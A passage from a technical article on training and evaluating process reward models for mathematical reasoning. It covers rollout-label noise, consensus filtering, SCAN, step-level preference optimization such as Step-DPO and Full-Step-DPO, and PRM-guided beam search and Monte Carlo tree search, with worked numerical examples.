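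This explanation is plausible, but the reversal is small. The new rollout labels scored only one point higher than the human labels, and about two-thirds of that gap comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math (41.9% versus 37.1%). All four PRMs also did worse than majority voting.

A comparison of two 72-billion-parameter models is better evidence that best-of-N is a poor test of how well a model finds errors. Zhang and colleagues' best PRM has an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, while an ORM from the same company has 38.9. Yet their best-of-8 accuracies were similar, at 69.3% for the PRM and 68.9% for the ORM. With 64 solutions per problem, on a partly different set of benchmarks, the ORM had the higher accuracy, at 60.5% compared with 59.2%.

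The ranking also depends on which model wrote the solutions. EurusPRM-Stage2, an open PRM based on implicit rewards, has an F1 of 31.3, compared with 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from Zhang and colleagues. Ding and colleagues found that EurusPRM-Stage2 was still the better selector for solutions by Llama 3.1 8B (57.4% against 55.4%), but the worse one for solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (69.2% against 70.1%).

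Some PRMs seem to score solutions mainly by their final answer. Zhang and colleagues found four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, that gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest step score largely determines a solution's overall score when step scores are multiplied, and entirely determines it when the minimum is used, so these PRMs worked much like ORMs.

Zhang and colleagues also argue against multiplying scores learned from rollouts, because each score already estimates the chance of final success. They recommend using only the last step's score, but their results for other teams' PRMs don't support this very well. For three PRMs trained on rollout labels, the last score gave best-of-8 accuracies of 64.1%, 63.9% and 63.1%, and the product gave 64.2%, 64.2% and 64.9%.

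Best-of-N is still the right test for someone who only wants more right answers, but testing whether a PRM can find errors requires human step labels, such as those in ProcessBench. PRMBench, another step-level benchmark, separates kinds of faults, including redundant steps and unsound ones. A small check by Ding and colleagues suggests that such a breakdown is useful. Their PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

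### Consensus filtering

Rollouts and model judges make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step or both find no error.

Suppose rollouts find the right position in 50% of solutions and the judge does in 60%, independently. Suppose also that each method's mistakes are spread evenly over five other positions. The two then agree on the right position in 30% of solutions and on the same wrong position in 4%. The filter therefore keeps 34% of solutions, and 88% of those have the right label.

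In the experiment, the filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

Hard and soft labels did about equally well on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million left after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference before filtering. A soft label below 1 for a correct step makes it harder for the PRM to separate correct steps from wrong ones, and a soft label estimated from eight rollouts is crude.

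This method produced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Its 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5, while the judge, a model ten times larger, scores 61.2 when prompted to find errors itself. The filter therefore did more than pass on the judge's ability. This PRM also beat majority voting in best-of-8, 67.6% to 66.2%.

The arithmetic above assumes that the two methods make independent mistakes. The judge finds only 36.6% of the errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so it will often approve a wrong step that a rollout happens to repair. Both methods then label the step correct, and the filter keeps the solution with this false positive. The filter probably also discards many hard problems, because the two methods agree less often on them.

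### SCAN

SCAN (Self-Denoising Monte Carlo Annotation) is designed to clean rollout labels without a stronger judge, using Ding and colleagues' findings about where the errors occur.

1. A small model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem. The share with the right answer is the model's self-confidence, SC. Despite the name, this is a success rate measured against the answer key.
2. On problems with a high SC, solutions with right answers go into the training data as fully correct, without any rollouts.
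3. For solutions with wrong answers to such problems, the model generates eight rollouts per step, starting with the first step and stopping at the first one where all eight fail.
4. The steps just before that point get soft labels, because the real error is often slightly earlier.

If c is the share of rollouts from a step that succeed, the label is

min(c / SC, 1) for the detected error and the d steps before it, and 1 for all earlier steps.

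Ding and colleagues found that d = 2 worked best. Dividing by SC corrects for the model's strength, since a weak model often fails even from a perfect prefix.

In the faulty chain, step 5 is 5x = 6x − 7. Suppose the model solves the problem 80% of the time. Six of the eight rollouts from step 4 succeed, compared with one from step 5 and none from step 6.

| Step | Rollouts that succeed | Hard label | SCAN label |
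|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (sound) | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 5 (first error) | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels put the error at step 6. SCAN also detects the error there, but it trains the PRM with a soft label that marks step 5 as probably wrong.

SCAN used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to label 101,000 solutions, and the PRM trained on them reached an F1 of 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 for human labels. Adding 97,000 solutions labelled by two larger models raised the F1 to 59.1. Ding and colleagues estimate that producing the labels took 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling. In their ablation, the soft labels near the error and the division by SC each improved the PRM.

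The SCAN paper's headline improvement is from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained base model prompted to act as a judge. A fairer comparison, between SCAN labels and ordinary rollout labels, uses 100,000 solutions and adds a consensus filter with a 32-billion-parameter judge to both methods. In that comparison, SCAN labels raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8 and best-of-8 accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3%.

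Ding and colleagues estimate on ProcessBench that SCAN cut the share of noisy solutions from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model and from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama. Some of this drop must come from discarding problems that were hard for the models, and discarding them may have weakened the PRM. On OlympiadBench, the final PRM passed only 47.8% of the correct chains, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on PRM800K. SCAN also accepts every right-answer solution on easy problems without checking its steps, so it keeps those that reach the answer through faulty steps.

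In their work on the weakest-link rule, Jia and colleagues found much smaller gains when they applied SCAN to Math-Shepherd's solutions with an older 7-billion-parameter completer. F1 rose only from 27.8 to 29.1 with a Qwen-based PRM and from 21.8 to 25.9 with a Llama-based one. They appear not to have removed the hard problems before relabelling the steps near the first error. If so, the choice of problems and the quality of the completer may account for much of SCAN's success.

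### Removing repaired rollouts

Xie and colleagues deal with false positives more directly. For each rollout that reaches the right answer, they ask a model judge whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled. If so, they count the rollout as a failure for that step. In the faulty chain, the one successful rollout from step 5 might correct 2 × 7 to 14. Step 5 would then have no successes, and its hard label would change from 1 to 0.

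The judge only has to recognise a correction, which is easier than checking the mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter model did it about as well as one with 14 billion. With the smaller judge, agreement with PRM800K rose from between 61% and 67% to between 67% and 69%. The gains were largest for general models, which had started lowest. But the method can miss a correction if the rollout doesn't mention the mistake. It also cannot fix a false negative, because it only turns successes into failures.

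Xie and colleagues leave the remaining errors to the PRM itself. They train a PRM on the relabelled data and use it to score every training step. Wherever its score r differs from the current label y by more than a threshold δ, they replace the label:

new y = r if |r − y| > δ, otherwise y.

They then train again on the new labels. They do this three times, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1.

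The results below come from PRMs with 7 billion parameters, all trained on the same 128,000 solutions. The best-of-8 figures are averages over four benchmarks, with solutions generated by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing repaired rollouts | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After three rounds of refinement | 57.4 | 75.9% |

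The middle F1 is probably too low, because the accuracies Xie and colleagues list for that PRM give an F1 of about 47. More of the gain may therefore come from the first stage and less from the second. The two measures improved together here, unlike in the Qwen comparison. Even so, the final PRM only matched majority voting (75.8%), and the first PRM did worse than taking a single solution without any selection (72.7%).

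### When a model's confidence entrenches errors

Replacing labels with the PRM's own scores assumes that a strong disagreement between the two usually means the label is wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that little noise remains after the first stage. But they trained on labels from a completer whose relabelled steps still disagreed with PRM800K about 31% of the time.

At that error rate, a replaced label is more likely to have been wrong than right only if the PRM's predictions differ from wrong labels at least 2.2 times as often as from right ones (0.69/0.31). This is easier to achieve when errors are random. A PRM cannot predict random errors from the text, so it tends to learn the pattern behind the correct labels, and its predictions differ from the labels that break it. It learns systematic errors as part of the pattern, so its predictions tend to match those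 wrong labels.

Suppose 100 correct steps look alike to the PRM, and the rollouts mislabelled some of them as 0. The PRM learns to give each step the average of the 100 labels. The first round of refinement then begins, with δ = 0.3.

| Steps mislabelled | Score the PRM learns | Labels it replaces | Average label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 0.8 | the 20 wrong ones | 0.96 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.2 | the 20 right ones | 0.04 |

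Refinement pushes a group of similar steps towards the label that most of them already have, so it repairs the labels in the first case but overwrites the only correct ones in the second. The second case is likely when the completer nearly always fails, such as on olympiad problems, and false negatives there are the errors that this stage was meant to correct.

The results fit this account. Refinement raised the share of correct chains that the PRM passed from 55.7% to 61.9% on Omni-MATH, but lowered it from 61.2% to 60.5% on OlympiadBench. Most of the overall improvement came from finding more errors. ProcessBench uses human labels, so the rise in F1 is real, but an average can improve even if the labels for one kind of problem get worse.

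Jia and colleagues found a related problem in weakest-link training. The weights in their weighted sum depend on the model's predictions for the prefixes. If the gradient passes through these weights, training can push a prefix's low error probability even lower when the chain has a wrong answer. For example, with a temperature of 0.2 and a combined prediction of 0.7, this happens to any prefix with an error probability below 0.5. Training can then reinforce an early wrong guess about where the error is. Treating the weights as constants in the gradient prevents this, and it raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

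Errors are less likely to become entrenched when there is an outside source of information. Consensus filtering uses a separate judge, and SCAN uses the answer key to calculate its success rate. Refinement by the PRM alone has neither, so it would be sensible to check each round against a small set of human labels and report results separately for easy and hard problems.

### Mislabelled chains in weakest-link training

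Weakest-link training doesn't use rollout labels, but chains that reach the right answer through faulty steps still get the wrong label. Jia and colleagues tested how much this matters by deliberately adding such chains.

They started with 30,000 chains from PRM800K, half of them with errors, and labelled each chain according to the human step labels. They then replaced between 5% and 20% of the correct chains with flawed ones, which they labelled as correct.

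| Correct chains replaced | Average ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3 |
| 5% | 62.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 |
| 15% | 62.8 |
| 20% | 62.0 |

Replacing 20% lowered the score by 2.4 points. Most of the loss appeared at 5%, and the score at 15% was slightly higher than at 5% or 10%, so some of the differences are probably random variation between training runs. The percentages refer only to the correct half of the chains, so even at 20%, the highest noise level, only one chain in ten had the wrong label.

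An error rate of 20% is realistic for competition problems, since the ProcessBench annotators found a wrong step in 18.8% of the MATH solutions that reached the right answer. For Omni-MATH, the figure was 51.8%, far above the rates Jia and colleagues tested. They also didn't add the same errors to the training data of any other method, so it is unclear whether the weakest-link rule is more robust to them than other methods are.

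## Learning from preferences between reasoning steps

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can also train a policy on reasoning chains. The difficult part is choosing the preference pairs.

### Why whole-solution pairs help little

The easiest preference pair to make for a mathematics problem consists of a solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. Suppose the preferred solution to the fraction problem is the sound chain. The rejected one starts with "Let n be the numerator", correctly reaches 5n = 2(3n − 7), and then goes wrong with 5n = 6n − 7. The log-probability of a chain is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so a DPO update pushes down all six steps of the rejected solution with the same weight, although the first four are correct.

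Correct opening steps appear in both preferred and rejected solutions, so over many pairs, the updates that raise their probability cancel some of the updates that lower it. The rest is noise, which grows with the number of correct steps before the first error.

This happens only because the two solutions begin differently. If both began with the same four steps, word for word, those steps would add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel in the loss. Most of the methods below therefore build pairs with a shared prefix.

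Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, found that DPO on pairs of whole solutions improved accuracy on MATH only slightly. Training on 5,000 pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 54.8% to 55.0% and a 72-billion-parameter one from 61.7% to 62.5%. The margin between preferred and rejected solutions on held-out pairs soon stopped growing.

### The Step-DPO loss

Step-DPO compares two possible next steps, a and b, after the same correct prefix p:

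L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(a|p)/π_ref(a|p)) − β log(π_θ(b|p)/π_ref(b|p)) ) ].

In the running example, p ends at step 4, a is "5x = 6x − 14" and b is "5x = 6x − 7". Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.6 to a and 0.3 to b, and β is 0.4, the value Lai and colleagues used for most models. The loss starts at 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the margin becomes 0.4 × (log 1.5 + log 6) = 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.35. The loss uses steps 1 to 4 only as context and doesn't use step 6.

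Both steps follow the same prefix, so ranking them by value gives the same order as ranking them by advantage. *GPO* (2025) proves that if advantages under the reference policy determine the preferences, the policy that minimises this kind of loss also maximises

E[ Σ log π(step | prefix) · exp(A/β) ],

where A is the step's advantage and the average is over chains from the reference policy. In other words, the policy imitates the reference model's steps but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. If the sound step 5 has an advantage of 0 and the faulty one −0.7, the odds between them go from 2 to 1 up to about 11.5 to 1.

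An optimum like this requires labels that follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that the worse step sometimes wins. If the better step won every time, widening the margin would always lower the loss.

### Locating the first error and resampling

Lai and colleagues built their pairs in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong answers.
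2. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model continues several times from the steps before the error. The researchers keep a continuation that reaches the right answer and take its first step as the preferred step.

The judge only has to find errors, because the model writes its own corrections. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.8% on MATH when trained on its own corrections and 55.1% when trained on GPT-4's. Lai and colleagues explain that the reference model gives GPT-4's wording a very low probability, which is hard to raise in training.

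The researchers recommend checking the preferred steps as well, again with GPT-4 or by hand, because a continuation that starts with a wrong step can still reach the correct answer by luck.

The full dataset has about 10,000 pairs. Training on it raised accuracy on MATH by 1.0 point for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, 2.6 for Llama-3-70B and 3.0 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. All three had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on 299,000 solutions. Gains on GSM8K ranged from 0 to 1.6 points. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused ability for the method to bring out. For the smallest model, 10,000 pairs gave the same accuracy as 5,000.

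### Errors introduced from a chosen step

In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) avoid the judge by starting from a correct solution. They cut it at a random step and let the model continue at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely and so causes more mistakes. They repeat this until a continuation ends on a wrong answer, then pair it with the original ending. A constant high temperature could produce garbled text, so they start at 1.1 and add 0.05 per step up to 1.4.

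The method assumes that solutions with right answers have correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions and found errors in 2 of their 369 steps. The ProcessBench annotators found far more such errors on competition problems, so the assumption is safer for easy problems than for hard ones.

The location of the error is also approximate. If the cut comes after step 4, the model may still correctly write "5x = 6x − 14" in step 5 and then make the error in step 6 by writing "x = −14". Training then lowers the probability of the correct step 5 along with that of the faulty step 6.

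Lu and colleagues apply the loss only to the text after the cut. This changes nothing mathematically, because the shared text before the cut would cancel anyway, so any benefit comes from the preference pairs.

They trained a Mistral-7B model that solves problems partly by writing code on about 18,000 of these pairs and 12,000 whole-solution pairs. Its MATH accuracy rose from 43.2% to 47.7%, compared with 45.7% for ordinary DPO with the same number of pairs. Two other 7-billion-parameter models and a 20-billion-parameter model also did better with the step-controlled pairs.

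### Sibling branches of a search tree

Tree search explores several next steps from the same prefix and estimates the value of each, so it produces preference pairs as a by-product. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) take one pair from each level of the tree, preferring the sibling with the highest estimated value to the one with the lowest. The estimates combine the correctness of final answers with the policy's own confidence that a step is right.

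One method softens each preference label according to how often its search visited the two steps being compared. If the search visited the preferred step 12 times and the other 4 times, the loss assigns a 25% chance that the preference is the wrong way round.

After each round of training, the updated policy builds new trees. Xie, Goyal and colleagues prove that training on a fixed dataset can fail when a different policy generated the data. If that policy almost never makes a certain mistake, the mistake will probably not appear in any pair, so the trained policy can fit every pair perfectly and still make it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 76.4% with fresh trees and 70.8% with trees from the initial policy.

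The results on mathematics were less clear. Training on step pairs raised a Mistral-7B model's accuracy from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH. Training on whole-solution pairs collected with a similar amount of computation gave 79.7% and 32.9%, slightly lower on GSM8K and slightly higher on MATH.

Label quality probably explains this. When the search also had access to reference solutions, its preference-label accuracy rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the policy reached 34.7% on MATH. The policy was no better than chance at judging MATH solutions without an example answer in its prompt (AUROC 48.1%), but its AUROC was 76.6% with one.

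Training on only the best and worst siblings discards most of the tree. *TPO* (2024) instead trains on a ranking of several branches. It also adjusts each step's reward based on its similarity to the step it is compared with, so that training concentrates on the steps where the branches differ.

### Pairs at three levels

Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, trains on pairs of three kinds:

- Solution pairs set a complete solution with the right answer against one with a wrong answer.
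- Inference pairs start at a step that lowers the success rate of rollouts. The rejected text continues from there to the wrong answer, and the preferred text is a rollout from the previous step that reaches the right one.
- Step pairs target calculation errors, which GPT-4 finds and corrects. The model then continues from the correction to check that it leads to the right answer.

MDPO uses a different loss as well. It replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, which needs no reference model, and asks the preferred text to win by at least a fixed margin γ:

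L = −E[ log σ( (β/|a|) log π_θ(a|p) − (β/|b|) log π_θ(b|p) − γ ) ],

where |a| and |b| are the lengths in tokens. Lin took this loss from SimPO, an earlier method for whole responses. With 30,000 pairs, Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved from 54.2% to 56.5% on MATH and from 81.7% to 83.4% on GSM8K. Llama3-8B-Instruct gained 1.2 and 0.9 points.

MDPO flags a step if the error rate of its rollouts rises at all, so false alarms are common. Suppose a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 0.6. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after, the measured success rate falls 40% of the time. If the method wrongly flagged step 3 of the faulty chain, the rejected text would begin with two correct steps.

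### Step pairs against whole-solution pairs

The next table gives accuracy on MATH for each method and for DPO on whole solutions from the same starting model. In these results, Step-DPO uses 5,000 pairs, and the tree method uses no reference solutions.

| Method | Starting model | Before | Whole-solution DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
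| Step-Controlled DPO | Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.5 | 58.1 |
| Tree siblings | Mistral-7B | 28.9 | 32.9 | 32.2 |
| MDPO | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.5 |

The step-level methods lead in seven of the eight rows, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. With 5,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so several of these leads are too small to trust on their own. The consistency across models is better evidence that step pairs help a little.

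Some rows also make the method look better than it is. With MathCoder, DPO on a smaller set of whole-solution pairs reached 42.9%, which cuts the method's lead from 2.2 points to 0.4. MDPO changed both the loss and the pairs. In Lin's tests, SimPO alone reached 54.9% and Step-DPO reached 55.1%.

### Full-Step-DPO

Step-DPO learns from one step per chain and ignores the rest. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, go back to whole-solution pairs but weight every step by a learned reward. They define the loss through its gradient:

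−β E[ w · ( Σ αₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ) − Σ αₜ ∇ log π_θ(bₜ) ) ].

Here aₜ and bₜ are the steps of the preferred and rejected chains, each given the steps before it, and w is DPO's usual weight for the pair. If rₜ is the reward for step t, the step weights are

- αₜ = exp(γrₜ) / Σⱼ exp(γrⱼ) in the preferred chain;
- αₜ = exp(−γrₜ) / Σⱼ exp(−γrⱼ) in the rejected chain.

Training therefore pushes hardest on the best-looking steps of the preferred chain and the worst-looking steps of the rejected one.

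Suppose the faulty chain is the rejected one, and it has four correct steps that each score 0.95, followed by two steps that each score 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, each correct step gets a weight of 0.14 and each of the last two gets 0.22. The four correct steps still receive 57% of the downward push, compared with 67% under equal weights. With γ = 5 they would receive only 3%, but the result would then depend entirely on the step scores. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when γ was too high or too low.

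The step scores come from a model trained on 32 sampled solutions per problem. Xu and colleagues gave every step the same label as the final answer, so the model is an outcome reward model that scores each step. Using more rollouts to label the steps changed best-of-15 accuracy by only about a point.

These are the MATH accuracies for the four models they tested:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
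|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO in every comparison, but by half a point or less on the two stronger models. Its leads were larger on MetaMath-Mistral and Llama-3. For the Step-DPO versions of those two models, Xu and colleagues used Step-DPO's published pairs, which neither model had generated. Lai and colleagues had found that pairs work better when the model being trained generates them. Full-Step-DPO also used 16 pairs per problem, which adds up to far more than the 10,000 pairs used for Step-DPO.

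DPO lowered Qwen2-7B's score from 53.9% to 20.0%, whereas Lai and colleagues measured a small gain with the same model. Choices such as β and which pairs to train on must therefore matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues report β = 0.05, which ties the policy to the reference model much less tightly than 0.4 would. Their method also gives long chains less weight than DPO does, because its step weights add up to 1 for each chain, while DPO gives every step a weight of 1. Some of the method's advantage over DPO may come from this averaging.

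### Reward models trained on step pairs

Step pairs can also train a PRM through the Bradley-Terry loss. Comparing two steps doesn't require deciding whether either is correct, which helps when both are valid but one is more promising. CausalFlow, by Liu and colleagues, produces such pairs for agents that act over many steps. It changes individual steps in a failed run to find which one caused the failure, then pairs that step with a validated correction. The pairs can train either a reward model or a policy.

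The drawback is that the loss constrains only the differences between siblings' scores. If the sound version of step 5 scores 2 and the faulty one scores −1, the loss is 0.05, the same as if they scored 7 and 4.

Such a PRM can choose among next steps in a search. It is less suited to best-of-N, which compares steps from different chains, or to ProcessBench, which needs a threshold for calling a step wrong. One sibling step is preferred over the other even when both are wrong. Adding some absolute step labels, or pairs of partial solutions with different prefixes, would put the scores on a common scale.

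### Graded preferences

A binary label doesn't record how much better one alternative is than the other. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge gives each chain a utility between 0 and 1, based on correctness, efficiency and coherence. A chain with sound reasoning and one arithmetic slip gets about 0.5, while a fundamentally flawed one gets about 0.2. An answer check would mark both incorrect. The method compares whole chains, so it grades partial progress without locating the error.

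For each of 450 problems, the model writes eight chains, one for each strategy, such as working backwards. It is first trained on 3,150 pairs that compare the best strategy with each of the other seven, then on 2,680 pairs that compare better and worse executions of the same strategy. Many of the better executions come from the model repairing low-scoring chains.

Mohsin and colleagues assume that chain a beats chain b with probability σ(U(a) − U(b)), which is 57% for utilities of 0.5 and 0.2. They prove that DPO's implicit reward then ends up equal to the utility plus a constant for each problem. As with step pairs, the proof needs labels that follow these probabilities, so it doesn't cover a dataset in which the chain with the higher utility always wins.

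They also calculate that, for eight chains, observing utilities directly is about 24 times as efficient as using binary comparisons. That seems too high, since eight chains form only 28 pairs, or 3.5 comparisons per utility score.

Across seven base models, the share of problems where the model chose the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks closest to the training data rose by up to 6.6 points. Adding step-level supervision reportedly improved results further, which makes sense because the two methods correct different faults.

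### When the preferred step becomes less likely

DPO rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected alternatives, even if both become less likely. The next table uses step 5 again, with β = 0.4. Its last column adds −log π_θ(a|p), the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred step.

| | Sound step | Faulty step | DPO loss | With imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
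| Intended result | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Both steps fall | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1.25 |

The DPO loss is slightly lower for the last row, even though the sound step is less likely than before training. The remaining probability, 0.58, has gone to other next steps that were not in any preference pair and may be worse than either of the two compared steps.

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. This happens because the loss is π_θ(a|p)/π_θ(b|p) times as sensitive to a small change in the probability of the rejected step b as to the same change in that of the preferred step a. The ratio is 2 for the reference model and 18 once a's probability reaches 0.9 and b's falls to 0.05.

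This lowers the probability of the rejected step more strongly, but the probability of the preferred step also falls because the same weights produce both. If one step begins "Multiplying out gives 5x = 6x" and the other "Expanding gives 5x = 6x", making the equation less likely after one opening tends to make it less likely after the other. The collapse of Qwen2-7B under DPO may be an extreme case, though accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm that.

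Iterative reasoning preference optimization, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the imitation term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π_θ(a|x) / |a|,

where λ sets the strength of the term and dividing by |a| averages it over tokens. In the table, which uses λ = 1 and treats the step as a single token, the term makes the last row worse than no training at all. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups the method with step-level ones, but it contrasts entire chains. The same term can be added to a step-level loss.

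If the label is flipped, the imitation term directly trains the model to copy "5x = 6x − 7", and the term doesn't weaken when the policy disagrees with the label.

### How rollout noise flips pairs

Suppose two sibling steps have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and each gets eight rollouts. Each step's number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The better step gets more successes 56% of the time, the worse step gets more 25% of the time, and they tie 18% of the time. A tie gives no label, so 0.25/0.82, or about 31%, of the remaining pairs are labeled in favor of the worse step.

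One remedy is to keep a pair only if the counts differ by some minimum.

| Minimum difference in successes | Pairs kept | Flipped among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 31% |
| 2 | 49% | 25% |
| 3 | 24% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% |

Requiring a difference of four cuts the flip rate in half but discards nearly nine-tenths of the pairs. Running more rollouts would lower the flip rate without discarding pairs, but it would take much more compute. Getting the flip rate down to 5% for these two steps would take about 130 rollouts per step, and roughly four times as many if the difference between their true success rates were half as large.

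Pairs that contain a clear blunder are much easier to label. With true success rates of 0.8 and 0.1, as in the sound and faulty versions of step 5, eight rollouts rank the pair wrongly about 0.01% of the time. If half of all pairs are like this and the other half are close, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, requiring a difference of at least three successful rollouts cuts the overall flip rate from 14% to 4%. It also cuts the share of close pairs from 45% to 20%, so the policy learns mostly to avoid blunders and learns less about choosing between two reasonable steps.

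A minimum difference offers less protection when the pair consists of the best and worst of several siblings. If five siblings all have a true success rate of 0.6 and each gets eight rollouts, the highest and lowest success counts will differ by about three on average by chance. The required difference should therefore increase with the number of siblings compared.

Without reference solutions, about 19% of Xie, Goyal and colleagues' labels were wrong. This is lower than the 31% for close pairs, as expected if some of their sibling steps were far apart.

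Reversing a preference label does less harm when the two steps are close in quality than when one is a blunder. But DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training. *CPL* (2024) adds estimated advantages to the loss to account for the size of the difference. Those estimates come from the same kind of noisy search, however, so an unlucky set of rollouts can both reverse a label and make the difference look large.

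## Tree search guided by step scores

In best-of-N, a reward model compares solutions only after they are complete. A PRM can also score unfinished solutions, so it can guide sampling while the policy is still generating them. The possible solutions form a tree of prefixes like OmegaPRM's, with the problem at the root and one step per branch. With four candidate steps at each node, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible six-step paths. A search algorithm uses the step scores to choose which small part of this tree to explore.

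### Beam search

Beam search works through the tree one level at a time. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used a version with N candidates and a beam width M:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step.
2. Score each one with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M candidates with the highest scores.
4. Sample M next steps from each of those, which gives N candidates again, and go back to stage 2.

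Tree search improves most on best-of-N when the policy can manage single steps but struggles to get whole solutions right. Suppose the policy gets each of six steps right half the time. One sample is fully correct with probability 1/64, and 16 independent samples contain a correct one only 22% of the time. Beam search with N = 16, M = 4 and perfect step scores would succeed more than 99% of the time, because it continues only from correct prefixes.

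When the scores are imperfect, the search can discard the branch that leads to the correct answer. Suppose the search on the fraction problem has reached step 4, 5x = 2(3x − 7), with N = 4 and M = 2. The PRM scores below are invented, and the last two columns show how each candidate would continue.

| Candidate for step 5 | PRM score | Next step | PRM score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 (sound) | 0.55 | x = 14 | 0.95 |
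| 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.80 | x = 7 | 0.90 |
| 5x = 3x − 14 | 0.60 | x = −7 | 0.40 |
| 5x = 6x + 14 | 0.30 | x = −14 | 0.35 |

Beam search keeps the second and third candidates and drops the only correct one. It can then reach the right answer, 14, only if a later step repairs the mistake. Best-of-4 would have completed all four chains, and choosing among them by the last score would have returned 14.

The risk grows with the length of the chain. If each round of pruning keeps at least one sound branch with probability 0.98, a sound branch survives 20 rounds only 67% of the time.

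### Lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search

Lookahead search extends each candidate by k more steps, with the policy always choosing the most likely token, and uses the PRM's score at that point to decide whether to keep the candidate. With k = 1, the search uses the last column of the table instead of the second, so it keeps the branches that lead to 14 and 7. Snell and colleagues count this as N × (k + 1) samples, so looking one step ahead doubles the number of samples.

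Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) never discards a branch for good. It repeats four operations:

1. Selection: start at the root and keep following the branch with the highest PUCT value until reaching a node with no branches yet.
2. Expansion: sample several next steps from that node.
3. Evaluation: score the new prefixes with the PRM, or run a rollout to the end and check its answer if the correct one is known.
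4. Backup: add the result to the running average of every branch on the path back to the root.

PUCT stands for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees". A common form is

PUCT(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far along branch a, P(a) is the probability the policy gives to that step, n(a) is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the total visits to all branches from the same node. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is large for steps with high probability under the policy but few visits.

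The next table shows three rounds on the same four candidates, with c = 1. The PRM's first scoring of a branch counts as one visit to it.

| Candidate for step 5 | P | First score | PUCT, round 1 | PUCT, round 2 | PUCT, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 (sound) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 | **1.11** | **1.16** |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.3 | 0.80 | **1.10** | 1.07 | 1.09 |
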